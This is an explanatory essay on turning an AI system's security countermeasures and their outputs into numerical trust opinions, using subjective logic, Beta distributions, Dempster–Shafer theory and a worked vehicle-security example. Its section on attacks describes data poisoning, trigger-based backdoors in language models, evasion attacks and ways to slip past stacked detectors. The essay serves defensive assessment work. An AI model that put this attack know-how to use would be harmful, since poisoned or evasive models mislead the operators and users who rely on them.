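# Quantifying trust in an AI system from its countermeasures and their outputs

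## What it means to base trust in an AI system on its countermeasures

AI systems that do consequential work usually have several safeguards. Engineers may screen the training data, check that nobody has altered the model file since training, and run detectors for manipulated inputs while the system is in use. These safeguards are called countermeasures, and they prevent, detect or limit attacks on the system. Quantifying trust from countermeasures means using the safeguards in place and their results to express in numbers how far someone should rely on the system's output.

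The result is a trust opinion, which gives separate figures for belief, disbelief and remaining uncertainty about one claim. The separate figures are useful because a single confidence score can be the same for two operators who see no alarms, even if one has working detectors that found nothing and the other's detectors are off.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Measuring trust requires separating it from trustworthiness, although everyday speech uses the two words almost interchangeably. *Creating Trust in Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), a white paper from the connected-vehicle industry association 5GAA, defines trustworthiness as the likelihood that a trustee (whatever someone relies on) will fulfil the expectations of a trustor (whoever does the relying) in a given context. It defines trust as a decision or attitude of the trustor. *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness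 in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction for AI and calls a user's trust calibrated when it matches the system's actual trustworthiness. Over-trust can lead to harm, and under-trust leaves useful capability unused. Both trust and trustworthiness can change during use, so *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for studying people who work with AI systems, tracks estimates of human trust and machine trustworthiness, and the signed gap between them, at each step of an interaction.

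Trustworthiness here means how reliably the system actually has the property in question, whatever anyone believes about it. Some definitions also require verifiability. ISO 5723, as cited in the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Trustworthiness in C-ITS*, requires the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. In *Network Attack Detection and Defense* (Dietrich, Kargl and colleagues), the report of an October 2023 Dagstuhl research seminar on AI and network attacks, a working group defines trustworthiness as "the verifiable absence of unwanted properties". Verifiability matters to anyone who has to sign off a system, but it fits badly into the quantity being estimated, because a model that has the property still has it if nobody has audited the model. If nobody can check the property, the opinion about the system should instead carry more uncertainty.

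### Attacks that a test score misses

The seminar report sorts attacks by the misplaced trust they exploit. A poisoning attack plants manipulated examples in the training data so that the model learns a pattern the attacker chose. Engineers can counter it by screening that data. An evasion attack subtly changes an input so that the running model misclassifies it. A detector can look for traces of such changes, such as unusual activity in the model's hidden layers. An attacker may also alter the model file between training and deployment. To guard against this, engineers can sign the file after training and check the signature before loading it, as secure boot in a vehicle checks the integrity of the software that starts a control unit. The report also covers attacks that steal a model or extract personal information from it. These threaten confidentiality and matter here mainly because knowing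 a model helps an attacker craft an evasion attack.

High accuracy on clean test data does not rule out any of these attacks. Accuracy is the share of test examples that a classifier labels correctly. It estimates average performance on inputs that resemble the test set, but an attacker can choose other inputs. A poisoned model can behave normally until a trigger appears in its input. The seminar report cites work on language models in which the words "Joe Biden" in a prompt could cause a wrong classification. A test set without the trigger would not expose the poisoning. An evasion attack leaves the model unchanged and manipulates inputs that arrive after the test. If somebody swaps the model file, the test result no longer applies to the model in use.

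The test data may also be bad. Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2025), in *PaTAS*, point out that a model can score 95% accuracy on mislabelled data. Their system, also called PaTAS, carries trust opinions through a neural network alongside the ordinary computation. In the experiments, it flagged predictions that were still accurate but relied on parameters learned from corrupted data, so trust can be low even when the classifier is right.

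A high probability reported by a classifier is not evidence that no attack took place, so it cannot substitute for countermeasures. The Dagstuhl group listed such probabilities among its possible evidence, with an assignment made at 90% counting as more trustworthy than one made at 50%. But Ouattara and colleagues caution that these probabilities reflect similarity to patterns in the training data and presuppose clean inputs, an assumption that is in doubt during an attack.

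An AI system is not trustworthy merely because it has a countermeasure. The Dagstuhl group notes that adversarial retraining, in which developers train a model on attack examples, does not help against unforeseen attacks. The group also notes that an attacker can find inputs that evade both a classifier and a second classifier added to check it. Some countermeasures are themselves trained models, and it is just as unclear how much to trust them as the models they protect.

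### Presence and output

Countermeasures give an assessor, the person or program that forms the opinion, two kinds of evidence. The first is that a countermeasure is present and working. The second is what it reports while it runs, which may be an alarm, a score, a status message or silence.

The clearest worked treatment of presence comes from vehicle security. Hermann, Trkulja and colleagues (2024), in *WIP*, assess an electronic control unit, one of the small computers in a car, by the security controls it contains. Positive evidence shows that a control is active and in a valid state, which they define as correctly configured, working as expected and not compromised by an attacker. Negative evidence shows that the control is inactive or in an invalid state. If no evidence arrives, for instance because the control unit could not provide it in time, belief and disbelief stay the same and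 the uncertainty remains. In their illustration, one control is missing from the application, which counts as negative evidence, and the state of another is unknown, although a checklist of installed safeguards would probably record both as "no".

Hermann and colleagues do not account for the output of countermeasures. They observe that some controls can detect and report attacks, that this "probably" requires a separate approach, and that a single detection might justify full disbelief in the system or the data item. Treating presence and output separately makes sense because they can have opposite effects on trust. When a working detector raises an alarm, it provides good evidence that the countermeasure is present, but also evidence against the input. An assessor who counted both as signs that the system is in order might let the alarm raise trust.

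Evidence that a countermeasure is in place usually applies to a whole class of attacks over a period, and it changes when somebody reconfigures or breaks the countermeasure. An alarm or a score that the countermeasure produces may concern a single input and be irrelevant to the next.

The claims that a clean output supports depend on what the countermeasure examines. A second white paper, 5GAA's *A Framework for Dynamic Trustworthiness Assessment in Cooperative and Automated Vehicles* (2025), warns that a validly signed message between vehicles may still contain incorrect or adversarial information. By analogy, a matching signature on a model file shows only that the file has not changed since someone signed it. If poisoned training data had already corrupted the model, the signature will still match.

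### Where the question arose

The calculus behind trust opinions has a long history in networks, where one participant must decide how far to believe another it does not control. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) describes the standard case, in which A trusts B to some degree, B holds an opinion about a proposition, and A needs to form its own. Work on networks continues, for example in *Framework of trust level assessment for trustworthy networking* (2025), a recommendation from the telecommunications standards body ITU-T.

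Vehicle researchers adopted the method because a modern car is itself a network of components from many suppliers. Hermann and colleagues recount that several groups used it to combine the outputs of detectors that look for misbehaving vehicles. Kargl (2022), in *Automotive Trust Models*, then asked more generally, "How will an IDS [intrusion detection system] alarm reduce overall trustworthiness of the system?" He listed intrusion detection, remote attestation, code review and certification among the possible sources of opinions, and concluded that basically every security and safety mechanism could contribute.

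The report of Dagstuhl Seminar 23431 does pose the question for AI. Nine participants, including Kargl and Hermann, discussed trust in AI-based network defence, using an AI system that classifies network traffic as their example. One of their four open questions about countering attacks was how to determine a trust opinion that reflects the system's actual trustworthiness, based on the integrated countermeasures "and also the output provided by the countermeasures". They did not answer it. Their main finding was that efforts exist, but no established method measures, estimates, improves and communicates the level of trust in an AI model. They suggested scoring each property from zero to ten in each phase of the system's life, based on the countermeasures present, but left open how to calculate the score.

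Later work covers parts of this. Hermann and colleagues quantify presence, but for control units in cars and with risk values they made up for illustration. PaTAS handles neural networks, but it takes opinions about the inputs and training labels as given and does not prescribe how to obtain them. Deriving those initial opinions from an AI system's countermeasures still relies largely on analogy.

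### Stating the claim

Nobody can put a number on the claim "the system is safe" because it doesn't specify an attack, a period or conditions of use. People who agreed on every observation could still disagree about whether the claim was true. An assessor also can't tell which evidence is relevant to it. For example, a signature check is relevant if the concern is altered files, but not if the concern is fog.

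In the first 5GAA paper, trust always concerns a concrete property, and a proposition states that some data or some component has that property. A proposition is atomic if it can be assessed directly from evidence and composite if it consists of several atomic ones. A usable proposition can be narrow enough to specify the data, the property and the place. Hermann and colleagues, for example, use the proposition that the integrity of the position data forwarded by one particular controller was not compromised in that controller.

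The claim "No attack determined this prediction" has the same merit. It is either true or false for any given prediction, and a tester who launches the attacks knows which, so the tester can compare opinions about the claim with the facts.

The claim is weaker than it may sound, because it does not imply that the prediction is correct. A classifier can misread a dirty sign without any attack, or read a sign correctly despite one. Ouattara and colleagues make a similar choice in PaTAS, where every opinion concerns the proposition that a quantity "is supported by reliable evidence". They state explicitly that the result is not a probability of correctness. However, a reader in a hurry may take a high score for such a narrow claim as a high score for the system.

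### The opinion and its projected probability

An opinion about a claim consists of four numbers, (b, d, u, a). Belief b is the share of support for the claim, disbelief d is the share against it, and uncertainty u is the share that stands for missing evidence. These three add up to 1. The base rate a is the probability the assessor gives the claim before seeing any specific evidence. The notation comes from subjective logic, Audun Jøsang's calculus for computing with opinions, which also has rules for converting counts of evidence into b, d and u. With no evidence either way, the opinion is (0, 0, 1, a). *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) gives the first three values for this case.

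When a decision needs a single figure, the opinion reduces to its projected probability:

P = b + a × u

The base rate determines how much of the uncertainty counts in the claim's favour. In one scenario, Hermann and colleagues arrive at b = 0.64, d = 0 and u = 0.36 for the position data, with a base rate of 0.1. The projected probability is 0.64 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.676, which they round to 0.68. An opinion with b = 0.68, d = 0.32 and no uncertainty would project to the same figure, although it would rest on ample, mixed evidence, while theirs is partly uncertain because evidence is missing.

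The base rate a deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. In a second scenario, in which most of the controls had failed their checks, Hermann and colleagues obtain b = 0.40 and u = 0.60. With their base rate of 0.1, this gives P = 0.46, which is below the threshold of 0.6 that they set for the example, so the vehicle rejects the data. With a base rate of 0.5, the same opinion would give P = 0.70 and the vehicle would accept the data. Hermann and colleagues justify the value of 0.1 by the small number of past observations of the component. But u already expresses that lack of observations, so lowering a for the same reason arguably counts it twice.

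### The road-sign example

The calculations from here on use a single invented example with made-up figures. A classifier in a car identifies the road sign in each camera image. Its developers have screened the training data, the car checks a signature on the model file, and two detectors examine every image for signs of manipulation.

Claim M is "the model was not tampered with". It covers poisoned training data as well as changes to the file, so both the screening and the signature check are relevant to it. Claim I, "this input was not manipulated", concerns one image at a time. The target claim is that M and I both hold.

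| Countermeasure | Claim | Evidence that it is present and working | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data screening | M | It ran on the whole training set | Examples it rejected |
| Signature check on the model file | M | It runs before every load, and the signing key is secure | Match or mismatch |
| Two detectors of manipulated images | I | Both are running and receive every image | A score or alarm for each image, or silence |

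The target claim is slightly stricter than "no attack determined this prediction". If someone puts a sticker on a stop sign and the classifier still outputs "stop", Claim I is false, and so is the target claim, even though the attack did not determine the prediction. An opinion about the target claim will therefore err towards caution in such cases. The target claim is too lenient in another respect, because it does not cover anything an attacker does after the classifier has finished, such as replacing the label before it reaches the brakes, and none of the four countermeasures would detect that.

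## Choosing a formal framework for uncertain trust

The four numbers of an opinion are only notation until an assessor has a rule for choosing them. Subjective logic has one for evidence that comes as counts. Suppose testers show one of the car's image detectors ten manipulated road signs, and it flags nine. For the claim "this detector flags a manipulated image of the kind tested", they have r = 9 favourable observations and s = 1 unfavourable one. The opinion follows from the counts:

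b = r / (r + s + W)

d = s / (r + s + W)

u = W / (r + s + W)

W is the prior weight, a constant, usually 2, that sets how much evidence is needed to reduce the uncertainty. With W = 2, nine successes in ten give b = 9/12 = 0.75, d = 1/12 ≈ 0.083 and u = 2/12 ≈ 0.167. If the testers use 1,000 images and the detector flags 900, the opinion is about (0.898, 0.100, 0.002). The success rate is 90% in both cases, but the larger test reduces u from 1/6 to about 1/500.

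The formulas assume that the observations are independent. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* defines independence as in ordinary probability, where one observation must not change the chance of another. Camera images are often not independent. If the 1,000 images are video frames of only ten signs, a hundred frames of each, the evidence may be worth little more than ten observations, and the first opinion is closer to the truth than the second.

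The same paper derives the formulas from four requirements: the ratio of b to d must equal the ratio of r to s, the three shares must add up to 1, u must equal 1 when there is no evidence, and u must approach 0 as evidence grows without limit. The paper concludes that W must be constant, but the requirements don't quite imply this. If W started at 2 and grew with the square root of the number of observations, all four would still hold, and u would fall more slowly. The reason to keep W constant is the link to ordinary statistics.

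### The match with a Beta distribution

Nobody knows the detector's true detection rate. A Beta distribution is a standard way to spread probability over the values between 0 and 1 that such a rate might have. Two parameters, α and β, fix its shape. Its mean is α / (α + β), and it gets narrower as their sum grows. An opinion corresponds to the Beta distribution with

α = r + aW and β = s + (1 − a)W

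The mean is then (r + aW) / (r + s + W), which equals b + a × u, the projected probability. Each new observation adds 1 to α or β, while the prior's contribution stays at W.

With a = 0.5, nine successes in ten give Beta(10, 2), which has a mean of 0.833 and the middle 95% of its probability between about 0.59 and 0.98. The larger test gives Beta(901, 101), with a mean of 0.899 and a middle 95% between about 0.88 and 0.92. At these settings the mean is (r + 1) / (r + s + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating a rate from few trials. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses it as the default unless domain knowledge justifies something else.

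*Subjective logic reasoning* (Müller and Buchholz, 2021) offers an urn model for readers who prefer it to probability densities. The urn starts with W green balls. The assessor adds a red ball for every success and a black ball for every failure, so the shares of red, black and green balls are b, d and u. To get the projected probability, the assessor replaces each green ball with one from a second urn, whose mix of red and black balls follows the base rate.

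Counting makes sense for a detector because testers can repeat the trial. Claim M, "the model was not tampered with", concerns a single model and is either true or false. The conference tutorial *Reasoning Under Uncertainty with Subjective Logic* (Jøsang, 2016) treats both kinds of case in one notation. Someone who has flipped a coin many times can be confident that it lands heads with probability one half. Someone might also give a probability of one half to Oswald having killed Kennedy, but have no confidence in that figure. For such one-off claims, the assessor sets r and s by judging how many observations the evidence is worth.

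Inverting the formulas converts that judgement into an equivalent amount of evidence, with r = W × b / u and s = W × d / u. Hermann and colleagues did not count observations to reach their opinion of (0.64, 0, 0.36) about the position data, but at W = 2 it is equivalent to about 3.6 favourable observations and no unfavourable ones. The formulas also show that u = 0 would require infinite evidence. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* excludes such opinions, partly because they overwhelm every other opinion in a combination. A matching signature on a model file should therefore never score (1, 0, 0), however strong the cryptography.

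### How much depends on W and the base rate

W works as a soft threshold. When the number of observations equals W, the uncertainty is exactly one half. The effect on a small sample is large:

| W | Opinion (b, d, u) from 9 in 10 | P at a = 0.5 | P at a = 0.1 | P from 900 in 1,000 at a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.818, 0.091, 0.091) | 0.864 | 0.827 | 0.899 |
| 2 | (0.750, 0.083, 0.167) | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.898 |
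| 10 | (0.450, 0.050, 0.500) | 0.700 | 0.500 | 0.892 |

Jøsang chooses W = 2 so that the distribution is uniform before any evidence arrives, and warns that a larger W would make opinions insensitive to new observations. But with W = 2, the distribution is uniform only when the base rate a is 0.5. With the base rate of 0.1 that Hermann and colleagues chose, the starting distribution is Beta(0.2, 1.8), which puts almost two thirds of its probability on values below 0.05. This is a strong assumption, even though W is usually called the "non-informative prior weight".

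The base rate a matters in proportion to u, because P rises from b to b + u as a goes from 0 to 1. For nine successes in ten, P ranges from 0.75 to 0.917. For 900 in 1,000, it ranges only from 0.898 to 0.900, so the choice of a makes little difference. With no evidence, P equals a. In the second scenario of Hermann and colleagues, where u is 0.60, the vehicle accepts the data if a is at least one third and rejects it otherwise.

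A low base rate at least errs towards caution. With countermeasures, a high base rate is the greater danger, because attacks are rare and the base rate for "no attack" is therefore high. Suppose one image in a thousand is manipulated, and the assessor sets a = 0.999 for Claim I, "this input was not manipulated". If both detectors are off, the opinion is (0, 0, 1, 0.999) and P is 0.999. An operator who looks only at P has no reason to switch the detectors on. The base rate is also unreliable because an attacker can raise the frequency of attacks at will, a problem that does not arise with dice or diseases.

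### Ordinary Bayesian updating

A statistician can derive the same Beta(10, 2) distribution from the test results without subjective logic. The usual method starts with a prior distribution, here the uniform Beta(1, 1), and adds the number of successes to α and the number of failures to β.

The Bayesian method accepts more kinds of evidence. Subjective logic's basic mapping requires every observation to count either for or against the claim. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* therefore compares each measurement with a threshold and records whether the system satisfied or violated it, so a narrow pass counts as much as a wide one. Bayes' theorem can use the measurement itself, provided that its probabilities with and without an attack are known.

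That proviso is hard to meet. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* says probabilistic models handle sparse and noisy data well, but lists their need for prior distributions and their computational demands as drawbacks. With a Beta prior and counts, the computation is just two additions. Finding the probabilities is the difficult part, particularly for attacks nobody has seen yet.

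### Dempster–Shafer theory and Zadeh's doctors

Bayesian probability divides belief among single possibilities. Dempster–Shafer theory, which Glenn Shafer set out in 1976, building on earlier work by Arthur Dempster, can also assign a share of belief, called a mass, to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. Suppose the classifier makes an odd prediction that points to either poisoning or evasion (a manipulated image). An assessor can assign a mass of 0.6 to "poisoning or evasion" and the other 0.4 to "anything, including no attack", whereas a Bayesian would have to split the 0.6 between poisoning and evasion.

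The belief in a set is the total mass that lies wholly inside it. Its plausibility is the total mass that overlaps with it. For a yes/no claim, only three masses are possible, b, d and u, so belief is b and plausibility is 1 − d. Subjective logic grew out of this special case. Jøsang's *Belief Calculus* explains that an opinion is a set of belief masses over two alternatives with a base rate added.

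Dempster's rule combines evidence from two independent sources. The assessor multiplies each mass from the first source by each mass from the second and gives the product to the overlap between the sets they were assigned to. If the sets do not overlap, the product counts as conflict. The assessor discards the conflict and rescales the remaining masses to sum to 1.

Lotfi Zadeh's objection to the rule dates from 1979. Doctor A gives a patient a probability of 0.99 for meningitis and 0.01 for a brain tumour. Doctor B gives 0.99 for concussion and 0.01 for a brain tumour. Multiplying the masses gives:

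| | B: tumour (0.01) | B: concussion (0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| **A: meningitis (0.99)** | 0.0099, conflict | 0.9801, conflict |
| **A: tumour (0.01)** | 0.0001, tumour | 0.0099, conflict |

The conflict adds up to 0.9999, which leaves only 0.0001 for a tumour. Rescaling turns this into 1, so a tumour becomes certain in the combined result even though both doctors consider it very unlikely.

Defenders of Dempster's rule blame the inputs. Doctor A rules out concussion and doctor B rules out meningitis, so if both are right, only a tumour is left. Bayes' theorem also makes a tumour certain if the doctors' figures are used as likelihoods and the three diseases start out equally probable. The R Project's *Zadeh Example*, a worked page for a statistics package, reports that Haenni made the argument about inputs in 2005. It also reworks the case, assuming only that at least one doctor is right. The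 mass on "meningitis or concussion" is then 0.9801, and the plausibility of a tumour is about 0.02.

Allowing for error in the doctors has a similar effect. Suppose each is reliable with probability 0.9, so that a tenth of each doctor's mass moves to "any of the three". Dempster's rule then gives about 0.47 each to meningitis and concussion, 0.01 to a tumour and 0.05 to "any of the three", so even this modest allowance for error removes the paradox.

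The critics have not accepted this. Tchamova and Dezert, in *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* (2012), argue that the rule gives one source dictatorial power and cannot manage conflict, and they instead recommend a rule from a theory that Dezert helped to found. Jøsang, Costa and Blasch, in *Determining Model Correctness for Situations of Belief Fusion* (2013), take a middle position, arguing that no single formal model suits every situation in which people combine beliefs. The defenders have the stronger argument about Zadeh's numbers, but their remedy requires the assessor to know how reliable the sources are before combining them. Daniel, a specialist in belief functions, says that the reliability and independence of sources are among the aspects of the subject that people frequently misunderstand.

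Zadeh's example matters less for a yes/no claim, because the effect needs at least three alternatives. If one detector gives (0.99, 0.01, 0) for Claim I and another gives (0.01, 0.99, 0), Dempster's rule returns an even split, as expected. The effect can still mislead an assessor who wants to diagnose the kind of attack.

### Keeping the conflict in view

Philippe Smets answered Zadeh with the transferable belief model, a variant of Dempster–Shafer theory. Users of this model normally combine beliefs without the final rescaling (Pichon and Denœux, 2010, *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination*). In Zadeh's case, the tumour keeps its 0.0001 and the other 0.9999 goes to the empty set, meaning "none of the listed answers". The assessor can read this as a sign that a source is wrong or that the list is incomplete.

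Decisions still need a probability. The model gets one by dividing each mass equally among the members of its set. Smets called the result the pignistic probability, from the Latin for a bet. For a yes/no claim it is b + u/2, the same as the projected probability at a = 0.5. This step does rescale the masses, so in Zadeh's case a tumour is again certain. The model's advantage is that the conflict is visible before this step.

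### Intervals instead of a base rate

Imprecise probability drops the demand for a single figure. The assessor states a lower and an upper probability, and everything between them remains possible.

An opinion without its base rate is an interval of this kind. Suppose an assessor does not choose a base rate and instead calculates the mean of the Beta distribution for every a from 0 to 1. With nine successes in ten and W = 2, the mean ranges from 9/12 = 0.75, which is b, to 11/12 ≈ 0.917, which is 1 − d.

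If the whole interval is above the threshold, the system passes whatever the base rate a. If the interval straddles the threshold, there is no verdict. This happens in the second scenario of Hermann and colleagues, where the interval runs from 0.40 to 1.00. Having no verdict is a problem for a moving car, which has to do something, but it reflects the uncertainty better than a verdict that depends on the choice of base rate. Intervals do not remove every arbitrary choice, since their width still depends on W.

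### Does an opinion add anything to a Beta distribution?

*Handling Epistemic and Aleatory Uncertainties in Probabilistic Circuits* (2021) describes subjective logic as an alternative, more intuitive way to write the parameters of a Beta distribution, together with a set of operators. A yes/no opinion therefore contains no more information than the Beta distribution it represents.

Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues (2014) make the most detailed case against subjective logic in *Can we trust subjective logic for information fusion?* They note that b, d and u always add up to 1, so one of them is redundant. For example, the opinion (0.10, 0.40, 0.50) is just the interval from 0.10 to 0.60. They add that the ends of an interval cannot determine the shape of a distribution within it, and that Jøsang had published three different mappings from opinions to the Beta distribution. They also reject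 his rule for fusing opinions and conclude that they cannot recommend subjective logic for fusion.

The redundancy is real but harmless, like the total on a balance sheet. The complaint about the mappings was fair. The opinion (0.75, 0.083, 0.167) with a = 0.1 maps to Beta(5.5, 1.5) in the 1997 version, Beta(9.2, 2.8) in the 2003–2004 version, and Beta(10, 2) in the 2013 book draft with W = 2. Practice has since converged on the second version with a general W, which both Jøsang's 2016 tutorial and *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) use. Anyone who reuses figures from an early paper still has to check which mapping produced them.

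The main objection holds whenever W and a are fixed in advance, because a reader can then convert a Beta distribution into an opinion and back without loss, using the formulas in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Approximation of Subjective Logic Operators* (2018). Without fixed values, the Beta distribution records less than the opinion does. Beta(10, 2) may represent ten tests and an even prior, or no tests and a strong hunch, with a = 0.833 and W = 12. The opinion is (0.75, 0.083, 0.167) in the first case and (0, 0, 1) in the second. Müller and Buchholz object for this reason that other methods cannot explicitly separate evidence from prior. A careful Bayesian can separate them by writing down the prior and the counts, but the opinion notation requires that record, which is useful when a supplier hands over an assessment that somebody else must sign.

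It also omits W, so a reader cannot recover the counts from an opinion alone. Five successes in ten give the same u as nine in ten, although the Beta distribution is wider in the first case. A reader may also mistake b and 1 − d for limits on the true detection rate, when they limit only the average estimate as the base rate varies. For nine successes in ten, b is 0.75 and 1 − d is 0.917, but Beta(10, 2) puts just 57% of its probability between them.

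Most importantly for security, u depends on the number of observations but not on their relevance. A thousand tests with one kind of sticker bring u down to 0.002 but provide almost no evidence about a different attack. An assessor who applies the opinion to manipulated images in general has to add the uncertainty about other attacks by hand.

### Matching the framework to the countermeasure

A Beta prior and Bayesian updating are enough for a detector with a proper test record. The methods are familiar, any statistician can check them, and the detector's score can enter the calculation directly if its error rates are known.

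The case for subjective logic is stronger when some of the evidence is missing. If the car cannot establish whether the signature check ran, an opinion represents this as high uncertainty (u), while a single probability doesn't show how much of it comes from the prior. Vehicle security and PaTAS both use opinions, so operators for fusion, conjunction and discounting have already been worked out. Those operators are mostly designed to give the correct projected probability, and the spread of the resulting distribution may be only approximate.

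Dempster–Shafer theory is useful when an alarm narrows the attack down to several kinds without identifying one. It requires more bookkeeping, since even four alternatives form 15 non-empty sets. If the list of attacks may be incomplete, as it usually is with an inventive opponent, the transferable belief model gives a better warning that the attack may not be on the list.

Intervals suit Claim M because nobody has a meaningful frequency for tampering with this particular model. They don't need a separate method. M and I are both yes/no claims with patchy evidence, so an assessor can write opinions about them, state W, and report the interval from b to 1 − d beside the projected probability. A reader who distrusts the base rate can then see whether it decided the result.

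## Scoring the countermeasures that are in place

Hermann and colleagues use a risk assessment to score the claim that one particular controller or model is intact, because counting test results doesn't work for that claim. They list what could go wrong and estimate how far each countermeasure reduces each risk. Each working countermeasure then adds belief in proportion to its estimated benefit. Car makers already have much of the input, because designing a vehicle to ISO 21434, a cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, involves a threat analysis and risk assessment.

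Their example is the earlier claim that nobody compromised the car's position data inside the controller that forwards it from the satellite-navigation unit to the central computer.

### Rating the risks and weighting the controls

The analyst rates each risk by how feasible the attack is and how much harm it would do. ISO 21434 proposes levels from 1 to 5. Hermann and colleagues use 0 to 4 to simplify the calculations, so 0 presumably means the standard's lowest level of risk rather than no risk.

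Run-time controls are those the car can check while it is running. For design-time controls, it relies solely on the designers' assurance. The analyst first rates every risk with just the design-time controls included, then rates the risks again for each run-time control, adding only that control to the design-time ones.

The example has five run-time controls, one of which is secure boot. MACsec protects traffic on the in-vehicle network, and TLS encrypts data end to end between two applications. Control-flow integrity detects operations that an attacker has modified in a running program. A hardware security module (HSM) keeps cryptographic keys out of the applications' reach.

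| Risk | Design-time controls only | With MACsec | With secure boot | With control-flow integrity | With TLS | With HSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised application | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Compromised operating system | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Interception of external traffic | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Compromised network firmware | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Interception of internal traffic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
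| Impersonation | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Physical attack on memory | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total risk** | **18** | **10** | **14** | **15** | **9** | **15** |
| **Weight** | | **0.30** | **0.15** | **0.11** | **0.33** | **0.11** |

A control's weight is the risk it removes divided by the sum of these reductions over all the run-time controls. MACsec lowers the total risk by 8, from 18 to 10. The five controls' reductions are 8, 4, 3, 9 and 3, which add up to 27, so MACsec's weight is 8/27, or about 0.30. The risk levels are only illustrative.

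### The opinion before any run-time evidence

The method next compares the worst case, in which every run-time control has failed, with the best case, in which all of them work. It converts the risk levels in each case into disbelief:

d = max{0.25 × (highest level − 1), average level / 4}

Hermann and colleagues combine the highest level with the average because the highest level alone would let a few serious risks dominate, while the average alone would let many trivial risks hide the serious ones.

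In the worst case, the highest level is 4 and the average is 18/7, or about 2.57. The two terms are 0.75 and 0.64, so disbelief can be at most 0.75. The remaining 0.25 is the starting belief.

The table has no column for all the controls together, but taking the lowest level in each row reproduces the published result. The total is then 5 and the highest level is 1. The first term is 0 and the second is (5/7)/4, so the starting disbelief is about 0.18. The remaining 0.57 is uncertainty, so the design-time opinion is (0.25, 0.18, 0.57).

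### Adding run-time evidence

Each control can shift its weight times 0.57 out of uncertainty. Positive evidence moves this share to belief, negative evidence moves it to disbelief, and without evidence it stays where it is. Hermann and colleagues work through two scenarios:

| Control | Share it can shift | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | 0.17 | Belief | Belief |
| Secure boot | 0.09 | Belief | Disbelief |
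| Control-flow integrity | 0.06 | Disbelief | Disbelief |
| TLS | 0.19 | Belief | No evidence |
| HSM | 0.06 | No evidence | Disbelief |
| **Final opinion** | | **(0.70, 0.24, 0.06)** | **(0.42, 0.39, 0.19)** |

In the first scenario, adding the shares of MACsec, secure boot and TLS raises belief from 0.25 to 0.70. Discounting the two final opinions along the chain from the navigation unit gives the projected probabilities reported earlier, 0.68 and 0.46, of which only the first exceeds the threshold of 0.6.

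The demonstration consists of only these two scenarios. They show that the arithmetic can produce a plausible acceptance and a plausible rejection. Hermann and colleagues call the decisions correct, but they launched no attacks, and there is no ground truth for whether the position was false.

The evidence also has to come from somewhere an attacker can't reach, since a compromised controller could report that all its controls are fine. Hermann and colleagues suggest cryptographic attestation, in which the controller proves properties of its own state, but give no details. Their work was partly funded by the CONNECT project, which protects its attestation and security controls inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor, according to the European Union's research project database, CORDIS.

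### Certainty that rests on estimates

The weights always add up to 1, so evidence about all five controls removes all the uncertainty. If every control works, the opinion is (0.82, 0.18, 0). In this method, u covers only uncertainty about which controls are working, not about the accuracy of the risk levels, which are expert estimates even in a real assessment.

The opinion (0.70, 0.24, 0.06) overstates the evidence. With the usual prior weight of W = 2, it is equivalent to about 23 favourable observations and 8 unfavourable ones, but the car had only the results of four status checks.

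A single rating can also decide the outcome. Suppose the analyst had rated the physical attack on memory 3 instead of 1. None of the five controls affects that risk, so their weights would stay the same, but the highest level in the best case would rise to 3 and the starting disbelief to 0.50. The first scenario would end at about (0.44, 0.53, 0.03), with a projected probability of 0.46, and the vehicle would reject a position it had previously accepted. A serious risk that no control addresses should lower trust, but with uncertainty (u) at only 0.03, a reader can't tell that the verdict depends on one debatable rating.

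### Controls that overlap

The five reductions add up to 27, although the initial total risk was only 18. If we take the lowest level in each row, all the controls together remove 13. The sum is higher because the analyst rates each control in isolation, so two controls that reduce the same risk both get full credit for it.

MACsec and TLS are the clearest case. TLS reduces every risk that MACsec reduces, by the same amount, and also reduces one risk that MACsec does not. If TLS is working, losing MACsec does not change the combined risk levels, yet the method would move 0.17 to disbelief.

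Hermann and colleagues acknowledge that they rate controls individually, but they worry about the opposite of overlap, where a combination may protect better than its parts suggest. They propose repeating the risk assessment for combinations of controls and giving those combinations their own weights. This would also deal with overlap, but the number of combinations doubles with each added control. Five controls form 32 combinations, counting the one with no controls, and ten form 1,024.

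The remedy could change the result of the demonstration. In the second scenario, MACsec works, three controls have failed and the state of TLS is unknown. If each combination again takes the lowest level in each row, the total risk is 10 without TLS and 9 with it. Applying the disbelief formula to these two cases gives (0.64, 0.32, 0.04) instead of (0.42, 0.39, 0.19). The projected probability for the position rises from 0.46 to 0.63, and the vehicle accepts the position. The ratings are invented, so they can't show which verdict is right, but the original rejection depends on adding up isolated weights.

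A score can avoid double credit without using weights. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) scores AI benchmarks by how they could fail. It multiplies each failure's likelihood by its severity, and a benchmark earns points equal to the amount by which mitigation reduces this product. One such failure, that developers can run a benchmark an unlimited number of times, has a severity of 0.8 and a likelihood of 1.0. The benchmark AILuminate earns 0.6 points for a safeguard that lowers this likelihood. Adding more safeguards could raise its total for this failure to at most 0.8, because that was the product before mitigation.

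### What changes for an AI system

An assessor who applies the method to an AI model needs a different list of risks. *CoEvolution* (Makris, Fournaris and colleagues, 2025), a plan for an EU-funded AI security platform, sorts attacks by whether they occur in training or in operation. It also distinguishes poisoning that makes a model useless for everyone from poisoning that plants a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger. This detail is useful because a safeguard may work against one variant but not another.

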